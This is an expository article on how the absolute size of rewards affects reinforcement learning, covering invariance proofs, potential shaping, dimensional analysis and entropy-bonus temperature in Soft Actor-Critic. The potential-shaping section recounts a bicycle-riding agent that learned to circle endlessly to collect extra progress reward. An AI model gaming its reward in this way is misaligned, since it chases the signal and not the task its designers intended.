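# When the absolute size of rewards matters in reinforcement learning: entropy bonuses, KL penalties and step sizes

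## Rewards, policies and two senses of "nothing changes"

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A reward is a number that the agent receives after it acts. Engineers use these methods to train robot controllers, game players and large language models. The task's designer chooses the rewards, and their overall size (the reward scale) is largely a matter of convention. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the subject with a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within 2°F of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. If the designer had chosen 0.1 or 10 instead of 1, the same way of running the heater would still earn the most points.

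People who trained neural networks this way found out early that reward scale can matter. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) tried several reward scales with DDPG, an algorithm for control tasks with continuous actions. Earlier work had often multiplied rewards by 0.1 to get better results. Rescaling had large effects, but they were inconsistent across tasks and scaling factors. The thermostat argument is still correct, but it is about which behaviour is best, and the 2017 experiments measured what a learning algorithm does.

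### States, actions and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the probability of each next state given the present state and action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the thermostat, the state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the physics of the room determines the transition probabilities.

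A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting, and learning means changing this rule. The policy gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. For example, "turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise" is a policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

The return adds up the rewards from some time t onwards, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Kevin Murphy's survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shows how the discount factor γ affects rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so an agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task never ends.

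Returns vary from run to run, so the theory works with averages. The value of a state is the average return from that state when the agent follows its policy, and the Q-value of an action is the average return when the agent takes that action first and follows its policy afterwards:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

Here E stands for the average over all the randomness in the policy and the environment. The difference between the two is the advantage,

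A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. Averaging V over the starting states gives a single score for the whole policy, J(π), and an optimal policy is one with the highest J. There may be several, if actions tie.

### One state and two actions

Most of what follows needs only a decision problem with one state and two actions. One action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. The episode ends after a single action, so discounting has no effect. A problem with only one state is called a bandit. Any policy here is fully described by p, the probability of taking the action that earns 1.

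The value V is the average reward, p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The good action has advantage 1 − p and the bad one has advantage −p, so when p = 0.5 the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying both rewards by a positive factor c changes the value to cp and the advantages to c(1 − p) and −cp. At p = 0.5, the advantages are then ±0.05 when c = 0.1 and ±5 when c = 10.

The two-action example is close to real practice. Lambert explains that training a language model from human feedback usually treats the prompt as the state and the complete answer as a single action that ends the episode. A prompt with one acceptable answer and one unacceptable answer is then the two-action problem, except that the model could also write an enormous number of other answers.

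To learn, the agent needs adjustable parameters, collectively θ. Give each action its own, θ₁ for the action worth 1 and θ₀ for the action worth 0, and turn them into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p = exp(θ₁) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₀))

Raising θ₁ relative to θ₀ raises p. *Small steps no more* (2025) analyses this arrangement for any finite number of actions, where it goes by the name of the gradient bandit algorithm. The learning rule is a policy gradient: move the parameters a little way in the direction that increases the average reward. For a one-step problem,

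θ ← θ + η∇J(θ), where ∇J(θ) = E[A(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)].

The factor ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more probable. The update multiplies this direction by the advantage, so it makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average actions less likely, in proportion to how far they are from average. The learning rate η sets how far the parameters move for a given gradient. In practice the agent estimates the average from the actions it tries.

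Two further quantities describe a policy without mentioning reward at all. Entropy measures how random its choices are:

H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

The sum runs over the actions, and the logarithm is natural. In the example, entropy is log 2, or 0.69, when p = 0.5. It falls to 0.33 at p = 0.9 and to 0 when the agent always takes the same action.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one policy has moved from another, typically from a reference policy π_ref, the model from which training began:

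KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also writes the divergence in a form that is perhaps easier to read, as the average of log π − log π_ref over actions drawn from π. This measures how much more probable, on average and on a logarithmic scale, the new policy makes the actions it chooses than the reference policy does. It is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference policy gives each of two actions probability 0.5 and training has moved p to 0.9, the divergence is 0.37.

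Suppose the reference policy is the undecided one, p = 0.5, and training moves the policy from there to p = 0.9. The table shows the effect of that move at each reward scale.

| Factor c | Average reward at p = 0.5 | Average reward at p = 0.9 | Gain in average reward | Entropy lost | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
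| 10 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The gain in reward grows a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but the entropy and the divergence stay the same because they depend only on the probabilities. The last two columns agree only because the reference policy gives both actions the same probability.

### An unchanged optimum and unchanged learning

The claim that multiplying the rewards "changes nothing" could mean that the optimal policy stays the same or that learning proceeds in the same way, and these need separate answers.

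In the two-action problem the average reward is cp, which is highest at p = 1 for every positive c, so the best policy is always to take the good action. Scaling rewards by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged well beyond this example. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, treats it as familiar from utility theory that a positive linear transformation of the rewards preserves the optimal policy, and examines which other transformations do so.

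"Nothing changes" can also describe learning, in which a learner starts with some policy and updates it repeatedly until it stops or settles. Suppose two copies of the same learner both start at p = 0.5 and use the same random draws, but one receives rewards of 1 and 0 and the other receives 10 and 0. Learning is unchanged if p is the same in both copies after every update. An algorithm is scale-invariant if this holds for every factor c.

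That standard is demanding, but some proven results meet it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners. One receives certain extra rewards, and the other receives none but starts from different value estimates. Wiewiora shows that, given the same experiences, both revise their estimates by the same amounts throughout. If each chooses actions by the differences between its own estimates, as nearly all learners do, they also choose their next action with the same probabilities.

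When learning does change, the two copies may differ only in how fast they learn, or they may settle on different policies. In the milder case, both end up taking the good action nearly always, but one might get there after a hundred updates and the other after ten thousand. The slower copy needs more computing time, and training may stop before it reliably takes the good action. In the worse case, one copy settles near p = 1 and the other not far from p = 0.5, however long they run. An entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for acting randomly, can cause this.

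Skalse and colleagues make this distinction clearer by asking which changes to a reward function preserve a given object computed from it, such as the set of optimal policies. They ask the same about policies that remain partly random by design, which need separate treatment. We can also ask it about the whole sequence of policies that a learner produces. Skalse and colleagues point out that a change that preserves an object also preserves everything that can be computed from that object. A learner's final policy is part of its sequence of policies, so a change that preserves the sequence also preserves the final policy. The reverse is not true, because learners with different speeds can reach the same final policy through different sequences.

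Between the optimum and the learning there is no such link, in either direction. An experiment by Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, shows the optimum staying put while learning changes a great deal. Their agent starts in the upper left corner of a grid and earns +1 only on reaching the lower right corner. It uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's Q-value and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Subtracting a constant from every reward left the best route as it was, yet the agent learned to reach the goal much faster. It even beat a method designed for exploration, which pays a bonus for rarely visited states. (This is a shift of the rewards and not a rescaling, but the logical point is the same.)

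The learning updates can also stay the same while the optimal policy changes. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. *ViRA* (2026) proves that the resulting advantages stay the same when each prompt's rewards are multiplied by a positive factor and shifted by a constant, even if the factors and constants differ between prompts. If a model has to do worse on one prompt to do better on another, multiplying the rewards for just one of them by 10 changes which compromise is best, but not the advantages that drive the updates.

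### What the size of a reward is relative to

In every case below, a reward's size matters only relative to some other quantity that the algorithm compares it with. Multiplying all rewards by c is like switching from metres to centimetres. The change is harmless if every length in the calculation is converted, but it causes trouble if one is left in metres.

A gain of 0.04, 0.4 or 4 in the table above is small or large only once an algorithm subtracts a penalty for the 0.37 of entropy lost, or for the 0.37 of divergence from the reference policy. How the gain compares with the penalty depends on the weight on the entropy (the temperature α) or the weight on the divergence (the KL coefficient β). Both weights are amounts of reward, but they don't change if someone rescales the rewards without editing the settings.

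The learning rate η works differently, because it converts an amount of reward into a distance in parameter space. Sun and colleagues remark that, for one widely used kind of policy gradient, dividing the learning rate by k compensates for multiplying the rewards by k. They then fix k at 1 for the rest of their paper, reasoning that only ordinary tuning of the learning rate remains. That seems reasonable when the learning rate is the only quantity in the algorithm whose effect depends on the size of the rewards. Many algorithms have several such quantities, and correcting one doesn't correct the others. For example, a smaller learning rate makes a policy with an entropy bonus change more slowly, but it doesn't affect the comparison between 4 and 0.37.

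Some of these quantities aren't listed in any settings file. In the grid experiment, one such quantity was the starting estimate. The network's Q-values began near zero, so once every step carried a negative reward, the actions the agent had already tried looked worse than the ones it hadn't, and it explored. Wiewiora cites earlier results that an agent whose starting estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal, whereas optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments.

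A starting estimate can interact with reward scale in the same way. Suppose the two actions in the example are instead worth 1 and 0.6, and a learner starts with an estimate of 5 for each and always takes the action with the higher estimate. Whichever action it tries, the estimate drops below 5, so it tries the other one, and it keeps switching until it settles on the better action. If the rewards are multiplied by 10, the actions are worth 10 and 6. If the learner happens to try the worse action first, its estimate for that action rises from 5 towards 6 while the other stays at 5, so it never tries the better action.

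## Which changes to rewards leave the best policy alone, and which leave learning alone

The proof that rescaling can't change the best policy takes a few lines. A return is a sum of rewards with fixed weights, so multiplying every reward by a positive factor c multiplies every return by c:

crₜ + γcrₜ₊₁ + γ²crₜ₊₂ + … = cGₜ

Averages behave the same way, so the score of each policy changes from J(π) to cJ(π). If one policy scored higher than another before, it still does. The policy at the top therefore stays at the top, and the ranking below it stays in order too. (A factor of zero would tie all the policies, and a negative one would turn the ranking upside down.)

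The argument holds only if every reward is multiplied by the same factor. *Reward Inflation* (2026) studies a training method that deliberately uses a factor that grows during training. Any fixed value of the factor gives the same optimal policy. But the algorithm learns from a store of past experience, the replay buffer, where old rewards were multiplied by a smaller factor than recent ones, so recent experience has more influence on the updates.

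### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant b to every reward in a task that never ends raises each return by b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ). Every policy gains the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying rewards by a positive constant c and then adding b, a positive affine transformation, changes J(π) to cJ(π) + b/(1 − γ), which also preserves the ranking.

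If the episode ends after T rewards, the gain is b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which depends on T, and the agent may have some control over T. Suppose an agent can press a button, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or wait, which gives 0. With γ = 0.9, pressing at once returns 1 and waiting forever returns 0, so the agent should press immediately. If we add 1 to every reward, pressing at once returns 2 but waiting forever returns 10, so the best policy is never to press. The best policy changes at b = 1/9, where both options return 10/9.

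Subtracting a constant from every reward can also change the best policy. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) point out in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that if the constant is large enough, it becomes optimal to end the episode as quickly as possible. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change the best policy in the two-action problem, because every episode lasts exactly one step. The same is true for a language model that gets one reward for a complete answer, if the answer counts as a single action.

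De Asis and colleagues also give a fix. A finished episode is equivalent to one that continues forever in a state with reward 0, so a consistent shift must add b to those zeros too. The discounted total of these additions can be included in the last real reward, which then rises by b/(1 − γ) instead of b. In the button example, pressing at once now returns 1 + 10 = 11 and waiting forever returns 10, which restores the original gap of 1.

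A shift that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged can still hurt learning. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three states, A, B and C, that follow one another in a loop. Moving from A to B pays 3 and the other moves pay nothing, for an average of 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the values of the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. These values share an offset of 100, which a learner whose estimates start at zero has to learn separately for each state before the differences of 1 or 2 become visible. Subtracting the average reward from every reward changes the values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. In the paper's experiments on continuing tasks, shifting all the rewards by a constant made standard methods perform much worse but did not affect methods that subtracted an estimate of the average reward.

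### Potential shaping

Designers often want to add a reward more informative than a constant, such as a small reward for making progress, but this can go badly wrong. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward repeatedly.

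*Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives a form of extra reward that avoids the problem, known as potential shaping. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over T steps, the discounted sum of these extras is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes, meaning that each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Bahrpeyma gives the conditions under which the last term also vanishes. In a task that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the usual convention is to give terminal states a potential of 0. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount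 and the ranking doesn't change.

A cyclist going round in circles gains nothing under this scheme. If two states have potentials 0 and 10, and γ = 0.9, moving from the lower to the higher adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward. Moving back subtracts 10 one step later, which is discounted to 9, so the loop adds zero in total.

The constant shift is a special case of potential-based shaping. Giving every non-terminal state the potential −b/(1 − γ) adds exactly b to the reward for each transition that doesn't end the episode. Terminal states must have potential 0, which produces the b/(1 − γ) correction at the end of an episode. De Asis and colleagues derive their correction this way.

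Another natural choice of potential is the value function V of some policy. The new reward is then r + γV(s′) − V(s), whose average over next states is the advantage A(s, a). *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies transformations that turn rewards into advantages like this. If the policy is optimal, the best action in each state has an average transformed reward of 0 and any worse action has a negative average, so an agent could act optimally by looking only one step ahead.

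The 1999 paper also proved that any other kind of additive reward may lead to a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) strengthens this by showing that even a designer who knows certain moves are impossible can't safely add anything else, provided that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions might lead to them. The idea itself is older; the course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

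### Where positive scaling drops out

So far the goal has been to preserve the best policy or the ranking of policies. Skalse and colleagues determine exactly which reward changes preserve each of a long list of objects, and Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add the ranking of all policies to that list.

Skalse and colleagues also describe S′-redistribution, which shifts rewards between the possible next states while keeping each action's average reward the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, its average reward is 5 whether the agent gets 5 in both states or 10 in one and 0 in the other.

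The table leaves aside rewards in parts of the environment that the agent can never reach.

| Object to preserve | Changes that preserve it | Is positive scaling among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Set of optimal policies | Any change that leaves the same actions best in every state | Yes |
| Ranking of all policies | S′-redistribution, potential shaping, positive scaling | Yes |
| Softmax or entropy-regularised policy at a fixed temperature | S′-redistribution, potential shaping | No |
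| Return of every possible course of events | Potential shaping with potential 0 at the start | No |

The difference between the first two rows matters when a learner isn't certain to find the optimum. If three actions are worth 1, 0.6 and 0, swapping the last two rewards keeps the same best action but reverses the order of the others. Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms often have no guarantee of finding the optimum, and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking.

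Scaling drops out between the second row and the third. A softmax policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(A(s, a)/α), where A is the advantage under optimal play and α is the temperature. The ratio of the probabilities of two actions is

π(a|s) / π(a′|s) = exp([A(s, a) − A(s, a′)] / α).

Potential shaping adds the same amount to the Q-values of all actions in a state, so it cancels in the difference between any two of them. Multiplying rewards by c multiplies the exponent by c, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by c. The policy that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus has the same form, with Q-values that also count future entropy, and the same changes to rewards leave it unchanged.

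Skalse and Abate find the same trade-off in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer infers rewards from behaviour. If the observer assumes a softmax policy but gets the temperature wrong, the inferred rewards still rank all policies correctly, because the mistake amounts to a wrong reward scale. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the softmax model, this is the only mistake about the policy's form that always leaves the ranking correct.

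Human judgements can also determine the scale of the rewards. In a standard model, a person comparing two courses of events chooses the better one with a probability that depends on the difference in returns, through the same softmax formula. At temperature 1, they prefer a return of 1 to a return of 0 about 73% of the time. If both returns are multiplied by 10, this rises to more than 99.99%. Enough noisy comparisons therefore reveal the size of the rewards relative to the noise, whereas error-free comparisons would stay the same if the rewards were multiplied by any positive number. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons give more information about the rewards than error-free ones.

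### Two standards for a learner

These theorems don't cover what happens during learning. The standard for that is the scale invariance defined earlier, which requires two copies of a learner, one with rewards r and the other with rewards cr, to have the same policy throughout training.

The numbers inside the two copies will usually differ, and often they should. A value estimate is scale-equivariant if the second copy's estimate is c times the first copy's at every step of learning. The policy can still be invariant if the rule that turns estimates into actions doesn't depend on their overall size. *ViRA* has an example of both properties. Its own advantage, which compares results across different inputs, is multiplied by c when the rewards are. Dividing it by a scale computed from the whole batch makes it invariant. The division cancels a single factor applied to the whole batch, but generally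 not a different factor on each set of answers.

Research on online prediction uses similar definitions. *Adaptive scale-invariant online algorithms for learning linear models* (2019) calls a learner scale-invariant if rescaling its input features does not change its predictions. Gokcesu and Gokcesu (2020) study a case closer to rewards in *A Generalized Online Algorithm for Translation and Scale Invariant Prediction*. Their algorithm combines the advice of several experts, and its performance guarantees still hold when the experts' losses are rescaled or shifted.

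*An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) considers continuing tasks and changes rewards from r to cr + b. If Q and V solve its optimisation problem for the old rewards, then cQ + k and cV + k solve it for the new ones, with k = b/(1 − γ). The policy update combines a value term with a term for imitating recorded actions. The imitation term doesn't involve reward, so changing the size of the value term would normally change the balance between them. The method prevents this by dividing the value term by the average of |Q − V|. The constant k cancels in the difference and c cancels in the division, so the update is the same at both solutions. An earlier method, TD3+BC, divides by the average of |Q|, which removes c but not k. The result covers only the solutions, so the updates before reaching them might still differ between the old and new rewards.

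### Q-learning from a zero start

For one well-known algorithm, a short proof covers the whole route. Tabular Q-learning keeps a separate estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving r and arriving in s′, it updates

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η)Q(s, a) + η[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

Suppose all the estimates start at zero and the agent explores ε-greedily, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. One copy of the agent receives rewards r and another receives rewards cr, with the same random draws used for both agents and both environments. We claim that at every step the two copies are in the same state and every estimate in the second is c times its counterpart in the first.

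The proof is by induction. At the start, both copies are in the same state and all estimates are 0. Since c × 0 = 0, the claim holds.

Now suppose it holds at some step. If the random draw tells the agents to explore, they take the same random action. If not, the first copy looks for the largest Q(s, a) and the second for the largest cQ(s, a). Since c is positive, these are the same action, and any ties are the same ties, which both copies break in the same way. The environment then moves both to the same next state, paying r to one and cr to the other. The second copy's new estimate is

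(1 − η)cQ(s, a) + η[cr + γ maxₐ′ cQ(s′, a′)] = c{(1 − η)Q(s, a) + η[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]},

which is c times the first copy's new estimate. No other estimate changes, so the claim holds at the next step as well, and by repetition at every step after that. The estimates are equivariant and the policy is invariant. The learning rate η needs no correction, and the proof still works if η or ε changes over time on a fixed schedule.

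It doesn't work if the estimates start anywhere other than zero, unless the starting values are multiplied by c too. For example, the agent described earlier started with estimates of 5 and got stuck on the worse of two actions after a tenfold rescaling. A minor caveat is that rounding on a real computer can turn an exact tie into a near-tie for some values of c.

Wiewiora's equivalence result covers rewards added by potential shaping, and its proof uses the same kind of induction. The proof requires a rule for choosing actions that depends only on differences between estimates, as ε-greedy and softmax exploration both do. For scaling, the rule must give the same action probabilities when all the estimates are multiplied by the same factor, and softmax exploration doesn't.

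The proof fails when the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α) and α stays fixed as the rewards are multiplied by c. In the earlier two-action problem with payoffs 1 and 0, suppose η = 0.5 and α = 1. Both estimates start at 0, so every copy begins at p = 0.5. If the first draw picks the good action, its estimate rises to 0.5c, as the induction requires. But the probability of choosing it again is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5c)), which is 0.51 for c = 0.1, 0.62 for c = 1 and 0.99 for c = 10. From the second decision onwards the copies follow different policies, so they may collect different experience and their estimates may no longer be proportional. Multiplying α by c as well makes the proof valid again, because Q/α is then the same in every copy.

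### A test from units

We can treat reward as a physical quantity measured in some unit, such as points, and check which of the algorithm's constants are measured in that unit. This is quicker than writing a proof by induction for every algorithm.

*Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes* (Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith, 2025) sets out the rules of dimensional analysis, familiar from physics, for reinforcement learning. Two quantities can be added only if they have the same unit, but quantities with any units can be multiplied, and their units multiply too. Exponentials and logarithms need arguments without units. If none of an algorithm's constants has a unit that involves points, switching rewards from points to tenths of a point can't change the probabilities it produces, because a probability has no unit. A constant whose unit does involve points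 has to be converted along with the rewards.

| Constant | Where it appears | Unit | If all rewards grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate ε | Probability of a random action | None | Leave it |
| Temperature α | J + αH | Points | Multiply by 10 |
| KL coefficient β | J − β·KL | Points | Multiply by 10 |
| Policy-gradient learning rate η | θ ← θ + η∇J | 1/points | Divide by 10 |
| Linear critic's learning rate | w ← w + ηδx | None | Leave it |

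The first three rows cover the exploration rate, α and β. The exploration rate is a probability, so it has no unit. Entropy and KL divergence also have no unit, so their coefficients, α and β, must be in points.

The two learning rates have different units. The softmax formula exponentiates the policy parameters θ, so they have no unit. The gradient ∇J is in points, because J is. The update adds η∇J to θ, so η must be in 1/points.

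Suppose the objective also has an entropy bonus and all rewards grow tenfold. Dividing η by 10 and leaving α alone gives the step

(η/10)(10∇J + α∇H) = η∇J + (ηα/10)∇H.

The reward part of the step is back to its old size, but the entropy part has shrunk to a tenth. Multiplying α by 10 as well restores the original step exactly.

A linear critic estimates the value of a state as V(s) = w·x(s), where x(s) is a list of numerical features of the state and w is a list of weights. After each step it computes the error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) and adds ηδx(s) to the weights. If the features have no unit, the weights and δ are both in points, unlike the policy's parameters, so the units of the update match only if η has no unit. If the weights start at zero and both copies see the same states and actions, the same induction as for Q-learning shows that the second copy's weights are always c times the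 first's. This argument is harder to apply to a neural network critic, because its estimates aren't proportional to its parameters and rarely start at zero.

The critic's learning rate can still depend on other units. If a feature is a length in metres, its weight is in points per metre, and η must be in 1/metres². *Adaptive scale-invariant online algorithms for learning linear models* addresses this problem for features. Ordinary online gradient descent isn't invariant to their scale, though the paper notes that it becomes invariant when its learning rates are tuned optimally.

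The test is reliable only if the list of constants is complete. The list should include hard-coded numbers, such as the threshold at which a program clips large rewards. It should also include starting estimates, since only zero is the same in every unit.

Charvet and colleagues used dimensional analysis for a different purpose, to make controllers that would keep working when a machine's physics changed. They removed the units from states and actions. For a cart balancing a pole, they divided the cart's position by the pole's length and the control force by the pole's weight. In simulation, controllers trained on one machine still performed well when the masses and lengths changed. Charvet and colleagues left the reward function as it was, but the Buckingham Π theorem behind their method also applies to rewards. The theorem turns a relation between d quantities built from k basic units into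 one between d − k pure numbers.

For a policy gradient with an entropy bonus on the two-action problem, the gap Δ between the two rewards and the temperature α have units of reward, and the learning rate η has units of 1/reward. Learning therefore depends on these three quantities only through two dimensionless numbers, Δ/α and ηΔ. Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies both numbers by c, and dividing η by c restores only ηΔ.

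## Entropy bonuses: reward size as the inverse of temperature

Of the two numbers Δ/α and ηΔ, the first determines where a learner with an entropy bonus ends up. In a task with many steps, such a learner maximises

J_α(π) = E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ)))].

At each step, the agent receives its reward plus α times the entropy of its policy in the current state. The bonus keeps the agent trying different actions, and the randomness that remains after training can make the policy more robust to errors in the agent's estimates. But the agent no longer maximises reward alone, and how much reward it gives up for entropy depends on how large the rewards are.

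### The scaling law

Split the objective into two parts, J_α(π) = J(π) + αK(π), where J is the ordinary expected return and K is the expected discounted sum of entropies. If we multiply both the rewards and α by c, the score of every policy becomes

cJ(π) + cαK(π) = c[J(π) + αK(π)],

so the best policy stays the best. If we multiply only the rewards, the score becomes

cJ(π) + αK(π) = c[J(π) + (α/c)K(π)].

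Multiplying the rewards by c gives the same best policy as dividing the temperature α by c. For example, making the rewards ten times larger leads to the same policy as dividing the temperature by ten.

Values obey the same law. The best policy for J_α satisfies the soft Bellman equation, which links the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

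V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/α)

The word "soft" refers to the second line, a smoothed maximum that approaches the largest Q-value as α approaches zero. If we replace r and α with cr and cα, then cQ and cV solve the new equations. Both sides of the first line are multiplied by c, and in the second line cα log Σ exp(cQ/(cα)) equals cV because c cancels inside the exponential. With γ below 1 and finitely many actions, this solution is unique. The factor c also cancels in the third line, so the policy stays the same.

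In the two-action problem with rewards c and 0, the objective is cp + αH(p). Its slope is c − α log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at

p = 1/(1 + exp(−c/α)).

The table gives the results for α = 1.

| Factor c | Temperature with the same effect on rewards 1 and 0 | Probability of the better action | Average reward lost | Share of the best reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.525 | 0.0475 | 47.5% |
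| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 26.9% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 0.005% |

With the smallest rewards, the agent does little better than chance, and further training won't help because the agent has already found the optimum of its objective.

### How much return the bonus can cost

There is a simple limit on the loss. Let π* be the best policy for reward alone and π_α the best policy for reward plus entropy. Since π_α has the highest combined score,

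J(π_α) + αK(π_α) ≥ J(π*) + αK(π*) ≥ J(π*).

The last step holds because the entropy of a choice among finitely many actions is never negative. That entropy is also at most log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, so its discounted sum is at most log|A|/(1 − γ). Rearranging gives

J(π*) − J(π_α) ≤ α log|A|/(1 − γ).

The right-hand side contains no reward, so the same limit applies whether the best possible return is 100 or 0.1. Suppose an agent faces the same four actions at every step, one of which gives a reward of r while the others give none. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 1.386 × 100, or about 1.4. If r = 1, the best return is 100 and the agent loses at most 1.4% of it to the bonus, though the actual loss is far smaller. If r = 0.01, the best return is only 1, which is below the limit, so the limit guarantees nothing. The agent then takes the rewarded action 47.5%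 of the time. With r = 0.001 it does so only 27% of the time, compared with 25% for choosing at random.

The proof doesn't apply to continuous actions such as motor forces. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, and it falls without limit as the distribution narrows to a single action, so the second inequality fails.

### The reward-scale experiment

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used algorithm for continuous control based on this objective. The algorithm trains a critic to estimate soft Q-values from stored experience and moves the policy (the actor) towards probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). The paper omits α from most of its equations because dividing the rewards by α has the same effect, so the scale of the rewards sets the temperature.

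Haarnoja and colleagues varied the reward scale on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight action dimensions. With small rewards, the policy stayed nearly uniform and failed to exploit the reward signal. With large rewards, the robot learned quickly at first, but the policy soon became almost deterministic and got stuck in poor solutions for lack of exploration. They tuned the scale separately for each task and reported that no other setting needed tuning. They chose 5 for Ant and three other robots, and 10 and 20 for two versions of a simulated humanoid. These scales are equivalent to temperatures of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 with the original rewards.

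The formulas predict the failure at small reward scales but not the one at large scales, since larger rewards bring the optimum of J_α closer to the optimum for reward alone. But the formulas assume correct Q-values, and early in training the critic's estimates are mostly wrong. At a low temperature, the policy still strongly favors the actions with the highest estimates, so it collects little experience that could correct them. A fixed temperature therefore has to be low enough for the final policy to earn close to the maximum reward, and high enough for the early policy to keep exploring.

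Researchers often test trained policies without sampling actions at random, which hides part of the return lost to the entropy bonus. Haarnoja and colleagues used the mean of the policy's action distribution instead of a random draw, and returns improved. The equivalent in the two-action problem is to take the more probable action, which is the right one at every reward scale. This is less reliable in tasks with many steps, because the soft Q-values also include future entropy and may favour the wrong action.

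### Letting the algorithm choose the temperature

The same group soon replaced the fixed temperature with a target entropy H̄, chosen by the user, in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). They observe that the size of rewards differs between tasks and changes during training as the policy improves, so a temperature that works early in training may not work later. Their method maximises the expected return subject to the policy's average entropy being at least H̄. Because the constraint applies to the average over states, the policy can be more random in states where the best action is unclear than in states where it's obvious.

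The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to the constraint:

min over α ≥ 0, max over π: J(π) + α[H(π) − H̄]

For a one-step problem this is the old objective with an extra term, −αH̄, that doesn't depend on the policy. The temperature has become a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm adjusts it alongside the policy, using

α ← α − λ[H(π) − H̄],

where λ is a small step size. If the policy is too predictable, α rises and the bonus gets stronger. If the policy is more random than it needs to be, α falls.

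Suppose the target entropy in the two-action problem is 0.325, the entropy at p = 0.9. The policy has p = 0.9 when c/α = log 9 ≈ 2.2, so α must settle at about 0.455c. That is 0.0455, 0.455 or 4.55 for c = 0.1, 1 or 10, and the final policy is the same each time. As a Lagrange multiplier, α is also the extra reward the agent would gain per unit of entropy if we lowered the target slightly, and this gain grows tenfold when all rewards do.

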